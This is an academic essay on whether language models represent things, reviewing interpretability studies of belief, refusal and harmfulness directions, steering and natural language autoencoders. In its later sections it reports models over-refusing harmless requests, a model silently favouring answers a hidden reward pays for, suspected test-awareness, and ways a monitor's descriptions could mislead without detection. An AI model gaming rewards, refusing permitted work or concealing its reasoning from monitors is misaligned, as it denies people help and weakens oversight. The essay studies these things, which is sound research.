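In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey argued that there is a job description for representations, and that a theory should use the term only for states that do the job. This would exclude states like the current in a doorbell's wire. The current flows when someone presses the button, but calling it a representation of a visitor adds nothing to our understanding of how the bell rings. Ramsey calls such states mere causal relays, and he puts the internal states of connectionist models in the same class. Like language models, connectionist models are neural networks.

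By contrast, he thinks a structure can represent something else if a system uses it because the two have the same shape. His example is a toy car that steers through an S-shaped tunnel with a rudder that runs along a groove of the same shape. Egan replies that the car could not get through any other tunnel, and cites the objection that by this standard a key would represent a lock.

Ramsey's requirement is awkward for Egan, because on her account a causal relay becomes a representation when a theorist interprets it by assigning it a content, and that content is not needed to explain what the system does. She rejects the requirement. If scientists ever explain how we represent things, she argues, their explanation will at some point have to stop using the notion of representation, and what is left may well look like relays. Biochemists explain life without a vital force, and we still accept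 that they are explaining life.

In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that deflationary accounts either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into ordinary realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. The comparison with life does not fully protect Egan from this argument. Biochemists gave up the vital force but can still distinguish a living cell from a dead one, and that distinction does not depend on who draws it. Egan distinguishes representations from other relays by how theorists interpret them, so her account preserves much less of representation than biochemistry does of life.

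### Whether a gloss can explain success

If a frog snaps at a fly and catches it, a realist will say that the frog succeeded because it correctly represented where the fly was, and that a description added for a theorist's convenience could not explain the catch. Orlandi makes a similar point about mathematical descriptions. If mapping a brain's states onto a function lets us predict what the brain will do, we should ask why the mapping works, and the realist answers that the brain really computes with states that have content.

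As Egan argues in *Explaining Representation*, the mechanism and general facts about its environment are enough to explain why a behaviour succeeds. A frog catches flies because small dark moving things trigger its tongue, and most such things where frogs live are flies. One can add that the frog represents a fly when studying its place in its environment, food when studying its nutrition, or a small dark moving thing when studying its visual system.

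Shea holds that correlations alone cannot show why an outcome counts as a success, but also denies that the choice of content is up to the theorist. Frogs survived because they swallowed flies, and the flies' black colour did not nourish them. The same reasoning applies to a rat that sets off for food from a place with a black dot on the floor. The rat's location explains why its route led to food, and hence why it learned the route, but the dot explains neither.

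Shea and Egan could agree about every step that leads from the frog seeing a fly to its tongue striking, but they give different accounts of mistakes. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, Shea can say that it has misrepresented the pellet as a fly, regardless of who is studying the frog. On Egan's account, the frog has made a mistake if we say that its state represents flies, but not if we say that it represents small dark moving things. Shea's account is better suited to explaining why snapping at the pellet is a failure for the frog. But Egan can accept the history Shea cites as a fact about the frog and its environment without calling it content.

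The realists are right that the frog's success depends on relations to its surroundings that no theorist invents. Egan agrees that a gloss has to fit those relations, since we couldn't justify saying that a state represents share prices unless it tracked the market. But, as with the bees' flight, these relations do not make content a cause of the movement. Egan's argument also does not show that the frog's state has no content of its own because, as Orlandi points out, a state can represent something even if we cannot say exactly what.

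### Predicting a language model's answers from one number

Dennett's approach suggests a test for language models that does not require looking inside them. If a model has something like a belief about a case, knowing that belief should let us predict its answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with nine models, using 500 cases in each of three subjects. In one, the model read a patient's details and judged whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to identify a hidden enemy among them, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

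The researchers asked the model sixteen questions about each case. One asked for a probability as a number, two asked how likely something was on a five-point scale, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions consisted of four problems, each framed in three equivalent ways. In one problem, for example, the researchers told the model to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that would win four points if the event occurred and lose one if it did not. If the probability is *p*, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means when *p* is above 1/5. A consistent agent that cared only about average results would therefore make the same decision in all three versions.

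Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1 lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. The model's stated probability varied randomly around *z*, and its probability *P* of answering yes to a decision question followed the formula

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

with constants *α* and *β* for each question and *β* always positive. A higher *z* thus makes a yes more likely. This restriction is important because, as the researchers note, one number could encode any behaviour at all if the formula were flexible enough. Sutter and colleagues had found a similar problem with unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms.

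The researchers fitted the formula on some cases. In other cases, they inferred *z* from a model's judgements of probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, and they also used decisions to predict judgements. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

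Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate when the researchers left one subject or one way of framing the decisions out of the fitting. Wording affected weaker models more, and they often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This difference was mostly absent in the strongest models.

In Dennett's terms, *z* is a short description of sixteen answers, and the success of the predictions shows the pattern is real. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for describing highly capable models. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Someone who thinks having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way can count the results as evidence that the models have them. A realist like Fodor will want to know what produces the pattern. A model might form one estimate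 of the patient's risk and use it in every decision. Or it might work out each answer separately from the patient's age and medical history, using different methods whose results agree because training has made them all fairly accurate. One number would predict the answers in either case, but only in the first would a single kind of internal state play the role of a belief.

The researchers also tested how far these beliefs belong to a model as a whole. They had two models write out their reasoning about a case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing from. What Smolin and Wilder call a belief therefore seems to depend on both the model's weights and the text the model has just written. Replacing the reasoning changes the answers,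 but it changes many features of the text at once, so it does not isolate a belief as their cause.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method can give researchers a precise description of the behaviour whose mechanism they want to find. If a model uses one estimate for every decision, some state inside it should vary with *z*, and changing that state should shift all sixteen answers together, as the formula predicts. If researchers could shift the answers only one at a time, Dennett could still say the model had a belief, but Fodor could not.

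## Refusal and the representation of harm in language models

A language model might refuse to explain how to make a bomb because it has a state that varies with harm and leads to refusals, or because it has learned to apologize whenever certain words appear. "It refused because it took the request to be harmful" is a causal explanation only if at least three things are true of the model.

1. Some state inside it varies with whether requests are harmful.
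2. That state is distinct from the decision to refuse.
3. Changing the state changes whether the model refuses.

Explaining a refusal by saying that the model represented the request as harmful requires an internal state that varies with harm. That state must be distinct from the decision to refuse, or the explanation is circular. Steering the model by changing the state must also affect refusals; otherwise, the state only accompanies them. Searle would also require the state's content to be intrinsic, which steering cannot show.

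### Sorting the model's mistakes

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in many chat models. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests. Other researchers often assumed that this direction represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

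Chat software adds markers after a user's request to show that the user's turn has ended. The researchers read the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last marker before the reply. The network can use the whole request at both, so a difference in the activations reflects what it has computed between the two positions.

When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, nobody can tell whether an activation reflects harm or refusal, because the two occur together. Researchers therefore looked at mistakes, where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They put the activations from refused harmful requests in one group and those from answered harmless requests in another, then checked which group the activations from the mistakes were closer to.

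| Mistake | At the end of the request, closer to | At the last marker, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply they grouped by what the model was about to do. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions, but only the last token showed the harm pattern for both kinds of mistake in all the models.

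Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. The activations at the last marker might also reflect harm, and the model may have misjudged some requests by that stage and replied accordingly. They used steering to rule this out. They derived a harmfulness direction from the average activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction from activations at the last marker.

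The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These numbers show that the directions differ but not what either represents, since almost any two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to right angles.

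### Asking whether a cake could cause harm

Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a cake, so the two have much the same effect in ordinary conversation. To separate them, the researchers told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. They instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This paired harmful requests with an agreeable word and harmless requests with a word that sounds like a refusal.

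| Prompt | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a cake? | Recipe | Refusal when added | Refusal |
| Could making a cake cause harm? | No | Certainly when added | No |
| Could making a bomb cause harm? | Certainly | No when subtracted | No |

Changing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake to "Certainly", whereas a direction that simply pushed the model towards refusing would have pushed the answer towards "No". In another context, the same change produced an apology. Both replies would have suited a harmful request. These results are good evidence that the direction is distinct from refusal and that changing it can change whether the model refuses.

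The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake to show that the model still represented the request as harmless. But a push towards refusal-like words would also produce "No", however the model represented the request. The bomb question suggests that this happened, because adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably did not make the model represent bombs as harmless, and the researchers themselves describe it as triggering words that express refusal. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would help to show whether the refusal direction leaves the representation of harm unchanged or only hides it.

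### Refusals without a judgment of harm

When a model refuses a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a frozen computer program, it often seems to do so without having mistaken the request for a harmful one. At the end of the request, the activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered, so whatever led to the refusal apparently came later.

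This is a problem for the explanation in those cases, but not for explanations of that kind in general. A person can also refuse a favour out of habit, and we would be mistaken to say she thought the favour was wrong. The claim "It took the request to be harmful" is more substantial if a model can refuse a request without taking it to be harmful.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result. In a plot of one model's activations, harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused lay among the prompts it answered. But the plot showed only the axes along which the activations varied most, and these mainly separated different tasks, so a difference in represented harm might not have been visible. The opposite mistake, answering harmful prompts, may be common in languages for which models have little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures,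 Not Representation Failures* (2026) concludes that in these cases harmfulness can be read from the activations but does not lead the model to refuse.

Harm and refusal still usually go together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reconstructs both of Zhao and colleagues' directions and measures requests along them in standard deviations of 10,000 harmless prompts. On the refusal direction, requests the model answered averaged 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations, and requests it refused averaged 6.3 to 8.3. In one set, 94 per cent of refused requests but only 27 per cent of answered ones passed a threshold that 1 per cent of the harmless prompts exceeded. Measurements along the harm direction followed the same pattern. We should expect this if a representation of harm normally leads to refusal. However, the researchers derived both directions by comparing harmful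 prompts with harmless ones, which would produce some agreement anyway.

### From bleach and bombs to harmful requests

A single harmfulness direction averages over many kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a possible explanation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model to break its activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to something recognizable, and traced which features strengthened which others.

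The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which release a toxic gas when mixed, although it would write one for either product alone. Its refusal therefore depended on the combination rather than on the name of one dangerous product. The researchers also found features for particular dangers that strengthened features for harmful requests in general, which in turn strengthened features that led to a refusal.

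The features for particular dangers responded mostly to ordinary text of the kind a model is first trained on. The general harm features were active mainly in conversations where a user asked for something inappropriate. The researchers suggested that the model learned about many separate harms from text, and that later training as an assistant connected them. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced the refusals, and these formed several loose groups, so a single direction that is either on or off would be too simple a description of refusal.

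Another of their tests bears on what these features represent. The model had written the word "bomb" in a conversation without refusing. The researchers then activated a feature at that word associated with making a bomb. This activated the general features for harmful requests, and the model could refuse at once. Activating features that respond to the word "bomb" in other contexts never made refusal the most likely reply, and raised its probability to at most 6 per cent. Refusal apparently depended on the request to make a bomb, not the mention of one. The researchers had to activate the feature at ten times its usual strength, so the test is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does.

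### Harm or alarming words

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may reflect differences in wording rather than in harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tests classifiers that use a model's activations to detect malicious prompts. In one comparison, the classifiers were at least 99 per cent accurate on four sets of prompts. The researchers then replaced the harmful parts of the prompts with harmless ones but kept the structure of the instructions. Accuracy fell to between 18 and 37 per cent because the classifiers labelled most of these harmless prompts malicious. They had learned to recognize trigger words and styles of instruction.

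In an exploratory report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace studied the same problem through the training of Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from many stages of training. They scored how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction scored above 0.9 even when the model had barely begun training and could not have represented harm. On reworded test prompts, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8, but scores were high again by the end of training. This suggests that the finished model had learned something less dependent on particular words. Different kinds of harm never merged into one direction, and privacy violations remained the furthest from the rest.

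*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides the best evidence against the explanation in terms of words. It uses harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. A classifier that relied on surface features scored 0.54 on these prompts, close to chance, while classifiers that read two parts of the model's internal state scored 0.95 and 0.99. The model, Falcon-Mamba, does not use attention, the mechanism by which most language models combine information from different positions. Even so, a single rotation converted the refusal direction from an ordinary model into one that controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba.

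Even if the harmfulness direction does not just represent wording, it might represent danger, illegality or moral wrong, among other things. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares it with a group of directions associated with moral concerns. In GPT-OSS, about 85 per cent of the harmfulness direction lay outside that group. In OLMo 3, the overlap was larger, and refusal depended on the overlapping part. Saying that the model took the request to be harmful may therefore be too vague to identify which state caused the refusal.

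### What the refusal direction represents

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal. Some concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as if it had a body. For each kind, they derived a direction by comparing prompts that a model should decline with ordinary ones.

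In Google's Gemma 2, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Directions for unsafe requests were closer to each other than to directions for missing information or abilities. Yet adding any of the eleven directions made the model decline at least 92 per cent of test prompts, half of which it had originally answered. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen were mostly similar, but adding the direction for incomplete requests barely changed how often Qwen refused.

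The model's stated reason for refusing depended on the direction. With the direction for incomplete requests, it expressed confusion, and with the direction for requests that treated it as human, it stressed that it was not human. A direction that makes a model refuse therefore need not represent harm, since a direction derived from incomplete requests can also make it refuse. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly affect how a model refuses, and they found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal. They measured the model's activity just before the reply, so their results do not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' evidence of a separate representation of harm at the end of the request.

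In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) changed the reason Gemma 2 gave for refusing, while it continued to refuse. The model usually refuses requests for help with weapons by saying that helping would be dangerous, and requests for its hidden instructions by mentioning that it is a language model. The researchers derived a direction from ten harmful requests and ten ordinary questions, such as what the speed of light is. They added this direction to the activations for ten prompts about the model's instructions and counted phrases such as "harmful", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" in its replies.

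| Strength of the added direction | Danger-related phrases per 100 tokens |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions of the same size gave values between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time. When asked for the text of its safety guidelines, the model originally introduced itself as an AI assistant, but after steering it replied that it would not provide information that could harm people.

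The opposite change was much weaker. When the researchers added a direction derived from questions about the model itself to harmful requests, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They concluded that the harm-related direction encodes both the kind of request and the wording of the refusal, while the other mainly encodes the kind of request. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' description of the activations before the reply as a shallow signal to refuse. The study used few prompts and one family of models, and its list of danger-related phrases includes some that are just common ways of refusing.

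The added direction might have made the model represent the question about its instructions as harmful, or it might only have made words such as "harmful" more likely. One way to help decide would be to ask the steered model whether the question could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with the cake. In either case, the model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused, because it had been refusing the same prompts before anyone added the direction. In a related test on 50 ordinary questions, strengthening harm-related features produced eight refusals, including one that described learning a language as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

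### The four readings again

None of these experiments refutes the vehicle-only reading, on which content plays no part in causing behaviour, because every change to what a state represented also changed its numbers. A defender can say that the weights turned the altered numbers into an apology in one context and "Certainly" in another. But on that reading, we have no reason to expect both replies to suit a harmful request. Someone who thinks the direction represents harm could have predicted both, and can also predict the replies to further questions.

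Anthropic's suggestion about training gives some support to the causal-relevance reading. If training connected features for particular dangers to refusal because those features were active when requests were harmful, then their relation to harm helps explain why they now lead to refusals. Dretske gave learning this role. However, the researchers inferred this history from a finished model, and following the features through training would test it better. Ludwig's objection to Dretske would also still apply, because a feature can vary with harm during training without yet representing it.

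The pattern reading fits the findings that features for many different dangers lead to the same result and that a rotated direction controls refusal in a model with a different design. But Pettit's version requires that any state that amounts to taking a request as harmful would have led to some kind of refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the models answered some harmful requests even though the activations for those requests clustered with those for other harmful requests. So representing a request as harmful at most makes refusal much more likely.

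When a model refuses a harmless request, an interpreter who looks only at what the model says in conversation would conclude that it judged the request harmful, but the activations suggest it did not. Dennett could answer that a good interpretation has to fit more of the model's behaviour, including its answers when someone asks directly about harm. Egan could accept every result and treat "harm" as a gloss on a direction that varies with harmful requests. She would still need the experiments with matched wording, because the gloss would be a bad one if the direction varied only with alarming words.

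## How experimenters decide what a state represents

If a mechanic disconnects a fuel gauge's power supply, the needle drops to zero. The power supply affects the needle, but it doesn't represent the petrol. Similarly, when researchers change part of a language model and the output changes, they learn that the part affects the output, but not what it represents. It might represent harm, illegality, alarming words or nothing in particular.

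### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023) proposed the criteria that Geiger and colleagues later adopted, and worked out how to test them, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In her hypothetical example, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that some pattern of activations represents whether a word is a noun or a verb. By Harding's criteria, the activations must carry information about the word's class, the model must use that information to classify sentences, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the word's class.

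To test for information, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the word's class from the activation, and try it on sentences it has not seen. If *Z* is the word's class and *h* is the activation, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. On the usual measure, a probe's average error cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A low error therefore guarantees that the activations carry information.

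Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe could learn to work out word classes itself. Harding tests for use by altering an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, then seeing whether the output gets worse in the way the explanation predicts. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two words should end up at about 50 per cent each. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its answer might be worse, but it would clearly still have the information.

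To test for misrepresentation, researchers would alter the activation until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gave a higher probability that the sentence was grammatical, that would be evidence that the wrong classification had caused the mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The correction test is still valuable because almost any damage to a network can make its output worse, but damage is unlikely to correct a specific mistake.

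The hardest part is changing one property and nothing else, because a single activation carries information about many properties. Removing information about singular and plural might also scramble information about sentence structure, which could be what the model was using. Harding recommends also training probes for the rival properties and checking that the intervention hardly changes their predictions. No list of rivals can be complete, and some properties a model uses may not match any human concept. If two properties are so closely correlated that researchers cannot change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

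### From Dallas to Sacramento

A good example of such a test is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that also traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorized this from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers found evidence of both. They labelled the features involved by looking at the texts in which each was active, then changed groups of features to see what effect this had.

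| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "Texas" features stay largely the same |
| Suppress the features for saying a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

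The California features came from the same question about Oakland. Replacing the Texas features with them gives evidence for the labels, as well as evidence that the Texas features matter, because the labels predict the new answer. If the features represent Texas and the rest of the process stays the same, substituting California should produce California's capital rather than some other city. The researchers chose their labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

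The swap also helps to rule out other labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an internal state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Of these, only Texas has a capital, so an internal state that combines with "capital" to produce "Austin" is more likely to represent Texas. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the features taken from the Oakland question partly represented its answer, "Sacramento", rather than California. To check this, researchers could make the same swap in a question about the state's largest city, where features that represent California should change the answer to "Los Angeles".

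Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether features represent meanings or only English words. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the features for small size with features for heat taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. If the heat features had represented only the English word "hot", we would not expect them to work in French or Chinese.

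One limitation is that the researchers found all these features in a substitute for Claude. They trained it to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million features, added corrections where the imitation was inaccurate, and copied the way Claude moves information between words. The resulting diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Šekrst and Geld regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard because Claude itself gave the answer "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented Claude's computation, the effects it predicted would probably not have appeared.

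The swap therefore shows that a certain change to Claude's activations works like replacing Texas with California, but not that Claude has a separate component for Texas matching the feature in the substitute. The number of features researchers find with related methods depends on how they set up the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that we should not assume there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions may be useful for different purposes.

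### Turning activations into English

Tracing features takes a lot of human effort for each prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that produces readable descriptions of activations directly. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages describing the activation. The reconstructor estimates the activation from those passages alone. The networks are trained to make this estimate as close as possible to the original.

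Anthropic explained the reasoning in its announcement. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers cannot check directly whether a description is accurate. They count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They score this by the share of variance recovered:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

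A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalizing the verbalizer for straying too far from their style. The descriptions still contain many false details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage did not mention. General themes are right more often than details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

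This approach has helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

They also used descriptions to change what the model wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and made related changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, subtracted the original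 from the edited one, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse" or "house", as intended. Some of the other lines were odd, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

As the researchers acknowledge, the edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked Claude for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of an activation at the end of the code, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so they took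 the result as evidence that the description had captured the model's "latent belief" about the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### Finding a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to apologetic words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model in this state is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction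 further from the original.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a result related to the relabelled numbers in the adding network. Suppose the verbalizer consistently swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalized", and the reconstructor reversed the swap before rebuilding the activation. The descriptions would mislead a reader, but every reconstruction would be exactly as accurate as before, so the score would not reveal the swap. The proof does not show that actual verbalizers use words in this way.

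Denamganaï also tested the descriptions on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Automated readers of the descriptions could usually tell which conversation an activation came from, but they were much worse at distinguishing a true account of the conversation from a version with one or two false details. For Qwen, a language model that read only the descriptions closed 12 per cent of the gap between a baseline with shuffled evidence and a perfect score, and for Gemma it closed about 25 per cent. When it read the conversations instead, it closed 92 to 100 per cent.

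In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï then ran each model again without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, even when it had caused the answer.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models trained to conceal a secret word. By applying a verbalizer to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, they recovered the word in most cases. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that is not in a model's output, but it does not show what that information does, which is the subject of Šekrst and Geld's objection.

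Changing a word in the description of the reward changed the model's behaviour, and because that word described the model's situation, the result might seem to answer them. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but interpret it more cautiously. The difference between the two activations carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt telling it that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the state is causally connected to the choice, but in their view the state could still be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output.

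The experiment does not establish that the original state caused Claude to choose an even number. Adding "penalized" might change Claude's answer even if that state had played no part in its choice, just as a driver who is told that a bridge is closed will take another route even if she had not been thinking about the bridge. Researchers could apply Harding's test for use by removing the information about the reward without adding anything about a penalty. If Claude then stopped favouring even numbers, they would have better evidence that the original state had caused its choice, though this would not settle whether to call the state a belief.

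The same problem affects a more practical use of the descriptions, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording, or the format of a standard test, would vary in the same way. They add that independent checks are hardest to find where they matter most, such as when a model has a hidden goal that nobody deliberately gave it.

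They do not recommend abandoning the method, but suggest presenting claims about what a state does separately from the details that identify it, and treating those claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them. The reconstructor makes such tests fairly easy. Researchers can edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rhyme.

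### A model's account of its own reasoning

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than tracing its features, but its account can be inaccurate. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The features the researchers traced worked differently. One set gave an approximate total near 92, while another gave a final digit of 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together these produced 95. Claude's account was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying the 1.

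The model seems to have learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. During training, it developed whatever internal steps produced correct answers, but it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written. A different model, given only the problem and its answer, could have produced the same explanation.

People also give mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people may rely on the context and on general beliefs about why people do things. In a later experiment, which Šekrst and Geld also describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice, and explained why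 they had chosen the face they had rejected.

These findings do not show that people are always wrong about themselves. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which cannot establish what any one person had access to. Other psychologists distinguish between reporting what was on your mind during a task, which people can often do reliably, and explaining why you reached a decision, which requires further inference. A woman may know that she was thinking about the price when she chose a coat but wrongly believe that the price decided her choice.

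A language model may not have even this kind of access to its own states, which limits the comparison with people. In some experiments, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald showed that these results establish only that a model can detect a change, not that it has direct access to what the inserted concept was. Researchers also test for special access by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does.

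When a model says that it refused a request because the request was harmful, the statement may be true, but it is weak evidence about what happened inside the model, because a second model that read the same request could give the same reason. Asking the model whether the request is harmful doesn't show why it refused either. It might correctly answer that making a bomb is harmful even if it refused because of a particular word. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program might also say that it was avoiding harm, even if its activations had represented the request as harmless. To test the stated reason, researchers have to change the state that represents harm, keep the wording fixed and see whether the refusal goes away.

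## Whether a language model's meaning is its own

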